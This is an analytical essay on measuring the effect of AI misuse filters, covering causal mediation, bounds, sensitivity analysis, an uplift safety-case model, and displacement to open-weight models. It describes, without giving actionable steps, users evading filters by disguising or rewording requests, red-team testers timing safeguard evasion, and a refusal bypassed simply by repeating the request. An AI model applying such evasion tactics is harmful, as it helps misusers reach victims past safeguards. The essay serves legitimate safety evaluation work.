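In the earlier example, people learn to evade a filter. Two classifiers, W and Z, each label every request as plain or disguised. Both make mistakes, and the company doesn't know how often. The company groups the requests by Z's label, then looks at W's labels and the success rate in each group.

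| | Share that W labels disguised | Success rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter, Z labels disguised | 68.8% | 26% |
| With the filter, Z labels plain | 35.2% | 14% |
| Without the filter | 17% | Unknown |

In the first two rows, success rises by 12 points as W's share rises by 33.6 points, a slope of 0.357. Extending that line down to a share of 17% gives 0.14 − 0.357 × (0.352 − 0.17) = 0.075. This is the correct value of E[Y(1, B(0))], and the direct effect is again −0.415. In the previous section, treating one classifier's labels as accurate gave −0.349.

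With more kinds of behaviour, a function h(W) takes the place of the line. Leaving out background variables, analysts choose it so that

E[Y | Z, A=1] = E[h(W) | Z, A=1],

and then average h(W) over users without the safeguard.

W's mistakes must not depend on the safeguard or on Z, and Z must be related to success only through the user's true behaviour. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably miss the same well-disguised requests, which would break these conditions. Z must also carry enough information about behaviour. If its labels were random, both groups would look the same and there would be no line to draw. Ghassami and colleagues' method still requires the cross-world assumption and no unmeasured confounding, so it solves only the measurement problem.

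*Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) shows how to estimate a range for the direct effect, rather than a single number, when researchers cannot observe behaviour but have one proxy for it. *Proximal mediation analysis* (Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) covers the opposite case, in which researchers can observe behaviour but have only proxies for a confounder. Its method might suit a confounder such as users' intent, for which past bans are a rough proxy.

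### Ranges instead of single numbers

Researchers can also drop an assumption they don't trust and report the range of values the effect could still take. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, compare the ranges that result from dropping different assumptions. They call a range's bounds valid if the effect cannot lie outside them, and sharp if it could equal either one.

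Suppose first that we drop only the cross-world assumption. Let p be the success rate with the filter if everyone behaved in a certain way, and q the share of users who would behave that way without the filter. The share of users who would both behave that way without the filter and succeed that way with it must lie between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

In the running example, plain requests have p = 0.05 and q = 0.90, and disguised ones have p = 0.30 and q = 0.10. Both lower limits are zero, and the upper limits sum to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Misuse without the filter is 0.49, so the direct effect lies between −0.49 and −0.34. Even under the worst violation of the cross-world assumption, the filter's direct effect would be a large reduction in misuse.

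The range is much wider if unmeasured intent or skill may also affect both behaviour and success. With the filter on, 38% of users ask plainly and fail. Only 10% of users would disguise their requests without the filter, so at least 28% would ask plainly either way and fail with the filter on. The rest might all succeed or all fail if they faced the filter but behaved as they would without it. E[Y(1, B(0))] could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.72, and the direct effect anywhere from −0.49 to +0.23.

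In this example, possible confounding by intent or skill matters far more than the disputed cross-world assumption. The second range still requires that who gets the safeguard is unrelated to how people would behave or how much they would misuse the system. Randomisation guarantees this, while a staggered launch only makes it more or less plausible.

Such wide bounds can still be useful when behaviour changes little. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that such bounds sometimes exclude zero. If only 10% of users disguised their requests, with or without the filter, and success rates stayed the same, the direct effect would be between −0.49 and −0.245.

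Switching to separable effects, which split the safeguard into a blocking part and a visible part, doesn't narrow the range. Breum and colleagues found that the sharp bounds are the same for separable and natural effects when unmeasured factors affect both the mediator and the outcome. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) extends such bounds to mediators with more than two values. A company would need this extension if users could ask plainly, disguise their requests or leave.

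### How strong would hidden confounding have to be?

Bounds allow for any amount of confounding, including amounts that nobody would believe. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers instead assume a limit on its strength and calculate how far the answer could move. *MediPFN* (2026) uses a simple rule for a hidden yes-or-no trait:

error ≤ G × D.

G is the largest difference the trait makes to the outcome. D is the largest difference in how common the trait is between treated and untreated people who behave the same way.

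In the trial with 200 malicious and 800 curious users, the mediation formula gave a direct effect of −88 per 1,000 users, but the true effect was −60. With the filter on, 20% of the malicious users who asked plainly did harm and none of the curious ones did, so G = 0.20. Malicious users made up 20% of those who asked plainly without the filter and 5.9% with it, so D = 0.141. The limit is 0.20 × 0.141 = 0.028, or 28 per 1,000, which equals the formula's error.

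A real company wouldn't know G or D and would have to defend a guess. If it guessed that G was at most 0.3 and D at most 0.2, the error could be up to 60 per 1,000. The direct effect would then be between −28 and −100, since only 100 people did harm without the filter. For the direct effect to be zero, G × D would have to reach 0.088. If a trait raised the chance of harm by 50 percentage points, D would have to be about 0.18.

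Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, let the strength of confounding vary with the treatment and the type of behaviour. For each combination, the error is at most

√(v × (γ − 1)).

Here v measures how much the average outcome varies with the hidden trait, and γ is the largest factor by which the share of people with any given value of the trait can increase once their behaviour is known. In the same example, v = 0.0064 and γ = 1.18, so the limit is about 34 per 1,000, above the true error of 28. Ohnishi and Li suggest judging v against the variation in the outcome that recorded data leave unexplained, which researchers can observe. Their method assumes that the treatment was randomised. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) provides similar limits for effects expressed as ratios.

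Outsiders need a company's detailed data to use these methods. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a method that requires only a published estimate and its confidence interval. It could help readers judge a company's claim about a safeguard's total effect, but it doesn't separate the direct effect from the effect of users' adaptation.

### Matching the claim to the data

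The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of data can support, and what else must be true for that claim to hold.

| Data available | Strongest justified claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse before and after a change | Misuse rose or fell, for unknown reasons | The counting method stayed the same |
| Misuse on platforms that got the safeguard at different times | Total effect where it arrived first | The platforms would otherwise have changed alike, and users didn't move between them |
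| Scores near a threshold and users' later requests | Effect of one block on behaviour, near the threshold | Users can't choose which side they fall on |
| Scores near a threshold and graded answers from the same exchange | Direct effect of a block, near the threshold | The same |
| Complete prompts from users with no safeguard | Natural direct effect on the model's outputs | Replay reproduces the real system |
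| Filtered misuse and comparable unfiltered misuse | Natural direct effect, as a ratio | Behaviour affects both in proportion, with no disguises aimed at the filter |
| Two independent, imperfect records of behaviour | Natural direct effect, as a single number | No unmeasured confounding, and the cross-world assumption holds |
| Accurate records of behaviour and of every confounder | A range for the natural direct effect | Nothing about the cross-world assumption |
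| Accurate records of behaviour, but not of intent | A wide range, often including zero | Who got the safeguard is unrelated to intent |
| The same records, plus a defensible limit on confounding | A narrower range | The limit is correct, and who got the safeguard is unrelated to intent |

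## Which effect should guide a decision about a safeguard?

A company may be able to estimate several effects of the same safeguard, and these can lead to different decisions. In the invented example of a filter that people learn to evade, 490 of every 1,000 people who want harmful help get it without the filter, and 200 get it with the filter, so the total effect is −290. If nobody adapted to the filter, 75 would get it, so the natural direct effect is −415. The table shows which effect to use for each of four common decisions.

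| Decision | Effect to use |
|---|---|
| Whether to deploy a safeguard | Total effect on harm in the world, including misuse that moves elsewhere |
| Which classifier to improve | Natural direct effect to find the fault, then the total effect of each possible fix |
| Whether to tell users about it | Effect of the notice while the safeguard is active |
| Whether to pay to prevent adaptation | Effect of the adaptation that the money would actually prevent |

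### Four decisions

Users adapt to a filter when a company deploys it, so the decision to deploy should depend on the total effect, including that adaptation. If someone gets harmful help by disguising a request, the victim is still harmed, even if the filter would have blocked a plain version of the request.

For the second decision, suppose a company has one classifier for hacking requests and another for fraud, and each has cut harmful outputs from 100 a week to 60. The total effects are equal, but when the company replays prompts from before the launch, the hacking classifier lets through 55 harmful outputs and the fraud classifier only 15. The hacking classifier misses many of the requests people were already making, so it needs better training on ordinary requests. The fraud classifier handles the older prompts well, but users have learned to get around it, so it needs training on recent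 disguised requests. The best argument for estimating the natural direct effect is that it shows whether a disappointing result comes from the safeguard itself or from how users respond to it.

But it is a poor guide to which fix to make first. In the running example, 5% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones succeed with the filter on. Suppose engineers have time to halve only one of these rates.

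| Improvement | Gain in the natural direct effect, per 1,000 users | Gain in the total effect, per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the success of plain requests | 22.5 | 10 |
| Halve the success of disguised requests | 15 | 90 |

Improving the filter on disguised requests would prevent nine times as much misuse as improving it on plain ones, because 60% of users now disguise their requests. Ranking the two improvements by natural direct effect would put plain requests first, because that measure uses how people would behave without the filter, when 90% would ask plainly. This comparison is only a forecast, since people whose disguises stop working may give up or invent better ones.

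A company deciding whether to tell users about a filter should compare misuse with and without the notice, with the filter on in both cases. If a hidden filter left behaviour unchanged, adding a notice would raise misuse from 75 to 200 per 1,000 users in the main example, but lower it to 50 in the version where the notice scares half of them away. The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limit showed that honest users also have an interest in knowing why an answer is poor.

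Gonçalves and colleagues recommend the natural direct effect for the fourth decision. It would help health authorities decide whether to invest in preventing risk compensation. For the filter, the gap between the two effects is 125 harmful outputs per 1,000 users. If each does $1,000 of damage, preventing all adaptation would be worth $125,000. But a real measure might prevent only a fifth of that adaptation, for example by reducing the share of users who disguise their requests from 60% to 50%. That would be worth $25,000, so a programme of identity checks costing $40,000 would lose money, even though it costs less than the $125,000 value of the full gap.

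### Adaptation as part of the threat

Misusers adapt because the filter works, so their adaptation is part of the threat. A health authority can ask vaccinated people to stay careful, but no policy can persuade criminals to keep sending requests that fail. The natural direct effect assumes that misusers behave as they would without the filter, and a company can't make that happen, except perhaps briefly by hiding the filter.

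Choosing by the natural direct effect can also lead a company to pick the worse safeguard. Suppose a rival filter lets 16% of requests succeed, whether or not users disguise them. Its natural direct effect and its total effect are both −330 harmful outputs per 1,000 users. The original filter has a larger natural direct effect (−415), but it is easier to evade, so the rival prevents 40 more harmful outputs per 1,000 users once people adapt.

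Wang and colleagues conclude that a similar problem exists in scientific publishing, where fixed tests of AI reviewers can overestimate how reliable they are once authors can query them and adjust their papers. People who want to get past a chatbot's filter have at least as much reason to study it as authors have to study an AI reviewer, although the evidence from Wang and colleagues doesn't concern misuse.

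When a notice mostly deters people from attempting misuse, the natural direct effect understates the safeguard's benefit. A company that wants to claim a certain level of protection can't assume its notice has this effect, so it should report the total effect.

Defenders of the natural direct effect can reply that companies do influence how users adapt. Vaccine research offers some support for this. Some studies found no change in people's behaviour after vaccination, and Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that good communication by health authorities may be one reason. A chatbot company can't rely on misusers' goodwill, but it can change the wording of its notices, check who opens accounts and limit how often people retry.

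A limit on retries can reduce misuse, but it works less well if users respond by opening more accounts. Suppose each reworded request has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. Someone who tries 20 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, the probability falls to 27%. But a person with four accounts gets 12 attempts and succeeds 72% of the time. The limit therefore achieves little unless the company also makes new accounts hard to get.

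None of these measures makes people behave as they would have without the filter. A user with three attempts left may plan each one more carefully than someone who has never encountered a filter. It is therefore more useful to compare misuse under both the filter and the limit with misuse under the filter alone. A company can measure this difference by randomly assigning the limit, which requires no cross-world assumption. The natural direct effect is still useful before a limit is introduced, because a small gap between it and the total effect suggests that there is little evasion to prevent.

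This reply also covers only how users adapt within the company's own product. A suspended user can still use another company's model or run one on their own computer.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues offer a way to estimate harm from users' evasion of safeguards. Their 2025 example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, concerns novices who might cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The example assumes that safeguards matter because they use up a novice's time.

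The model needs four main inputs:

- the number of attempts a year, a, and the expected damage from each success, D
- how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt, described by a probability density f(t)
- the chance p(t) that someone who spends time t succeeds, estimated separately with no assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards
- the time E(r) that it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

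The expected damage in a year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, they add the evasion time. If a novice sends Q requests per unit of time when nothing blocks them, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

In words, novices facing safeguards eventually get the same help and the same chance of success as they would without safeguards, but later, and some give up before then. The "uplift" that the assistant gives to misuse is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

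As an invented example, suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, and evading the safeguards doubles the time they need. Someone willing to spend 16 weeks then has the same chance of success as they would have had in 8 weeks without safeguards.

| Time a novice will spend | Novices | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 60 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
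| 16 weeks | 30 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 32 weeks | 10 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Expected successes a year | | 4.1 | 20 | 7.2 |

The uplift is 3.1 successes a year, and the safeguards prevent 12.8 a year. If the safeguards stopped every plain request and novices never tried to evade them, successes would fall to 4.1 a year. The natural direct effect would be −15.9, which is a larger reduction than a developer should count on.

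User adaptation enters the model through E(r). The developer pays skilled testers to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long they take. Testers may reword or split up requests, search the internet and buy known workarounds. When the developer would normally ban a tester, it instead tells them so and adds to their recorded time. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, and experts adjust that time to allow for illegal methods the team can't use.

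A total effect measured at launch may not last, because someone may later publish a workaround that unlocks every request. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this case with one set of example figures, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time.

The model leaves out other changes in behaviour. It fixes the number of attempts, so it can't show a warning deterring people or a widely publicised assistant attracting new misusers. If attempts doubled, the example would have 14.4 successes instead of 7.2. The model also fixes what novices ask for, so it misses blocked users who ask for help with an easier kind of attack instead. It treats time as the only obstacle, so fear of the police affects the result only if experts convert that fear into a number of weeks.

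The authors admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can set the inputs cautiously enough to compensate. They also limit the argument to novices with less than $30,000, and say it works poorly for harms that take only a few requests. Within those limits, the argument is a better basis than a block rate for deciding whether to deploy, because it addresses whether the remaining obstacles are enough to stop people.

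However, it doesn't let a novice switch to another system. Suppose a model with no working safeguards is freely available, and the three groups in the table would succeed with it 6%, 20% and 40% of the time. There would be 13.6 successes a year even if the company never released its assistant. Novices would use the other model instead of struggling with the safeguards, so the safeguards would prevent only 6.4 successes, half the earlier figure. Ignoring the other model makes the existing risk look lower, so it is a cautious way to estimate how much risk the new assistant adds. It is too optimistic for estimating how much harm the safeguards prevent.

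### Misuse that moves elsewhere

The same correction applies to the filter. On one platform, it cuts misuse from 490 to 200 per 1,000 people who want harmful help, a fall of 59%. If 100 of the 290 people it stops succeed elsewhere, overall misuse falls by only 190, or 39%.

How many people succeed elsewhere depends partly on how good the alternatives are. The most important ones are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can't monitor or ban everyone who uses such a model, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for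 most of 2025.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, six to seven months behind. The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, found that it averaged four months in the first part of 2026. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on 3 December.

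General ability can be a misleading guide to hacking ability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was more capable than Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November, five months after Fable 5's launch. But its developer, Moonshot, had deliberately reduced its hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the six-to-seven-month gap for hacking holds, an open-weight model should match Fable 5's original hacking ability in December 2026 or January 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

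A lag of a few months between models can also mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. If only the best models can carry out an attack, a filter on those models may leave misusers without a good substitute for a while.

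For easier attacks, misusers may already have another model that is good enough, even if it is far from the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A filter that stops a closed model from doing the same work will prevent little harm by people who know about GLM-5.3 and can use it.

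*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes enough expertise to concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. But people can also pay someone else to run the model, and they may not have to remove any safeguards. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models of similar ability. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but AISI got past this just by repeating the request. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in another evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.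 On safety, it didn’t*.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the difference between misusers explicit. The paper studies whether developers should withhold a model's weights, but a filter that withholds answers raises the same question. Commey supposes that sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of having one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

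At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year, 38% of people would have a substitute after six months and 61% after a year. If this rate applied to all 290 people whom the filter stops, and everyone with a substitute succeeded, the overall reduction in misuse would shrink from 290 to 180 after six months and 112 after a year. The rate may be close to zero for opportunistic misusers, who act mainly because misuse is easy, in which case almost all of the reduction would last. The baseline rate is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

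Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that debating access to Anthropic's most capable models no longer has much point. This goes too far if many misusers are opportunistic. Delaying attackers' access can also be valuable because, as AISI points out, it gives defenders time to prepare. But the delay reduces harm only if defenders use that time, for example to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get an equally good model.

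### Costs to legitimate users

Every decision about a safeguard must also account for the people the safeguard blocks by mistake. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1,000 of whom want harmful help, and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, or about 20,000 people. The number of people wrongly blocked per harmful output prevented depends heavily on which effect the company uses to count the outputs prevented.

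| Effect | Harmful outputs prevented | Honest users blocked for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | 415 | 48 |
| Total effect on the platform | 290 | 69 |
| Total effect across all systems | 190 | 105 |

Whether 105 is too many depends on the harm. It would probably be too many for stopping one crude phishing email, but very few for stopping an epidemic. Anthropic reasoned this way about Fable 5's original block on biology questions. It accepted many mistakes because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the block allowed Anthropic to release the model to everyone else. If the realistic alternative was to delay the whole release, biologists lost little from the block and other users gained.

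A filter can still burden a small group of users after a company loosens it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the August update still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Some of the people this affects work on preventing the harms the filter is meant to stop.

Blocking defenders can therefore add to harm. Suppose the filter prevents 190 break-ins but causes 50 others by stopping security researchers from finding flaws. The net reduction is 140, but a study that counted only misusers' requests would miss the 50 added break-ins. Defenders may also find it harder than attackers to get a substitute. In Commey's baseline, defenders find one at a rate of 0.70 a year, so only half would have one after a year, compared with 61% of sophisticated adversaries. Commey recommends measuring how much a safeguard deters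 misuse separately from how much it hinders legitimate work, since a single average could hide losses that outweigh the gains.

Companies can reduce these burdens by treating accounts differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is taking account of "a range of account trust signals" as it tries to block fewer legitimate requests. This could spare an established researcher while keeping the filter strict for a new account that has just had several requests blocked. But honest newcomers and people who can't easily prove their identity would bear more of the burden, and people intent on misuse would have a reason to buy or steal trusted accounts.

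Mills (2024) argues in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* that companies should restrict a technology only to prevent accidental misuse or, by proportionate means, to stop people from violating others' rights. On this view, a filter that only enforces a company's tastes is wrong however well it works. A filter against hacking or sexual images of real people could be justified, but whether it is proportionate depends on how well it protects potential victims. If most of the people it stops succeed elsewhere, it protects few victims while restricting many honest users, even if its natural direct effect is large.
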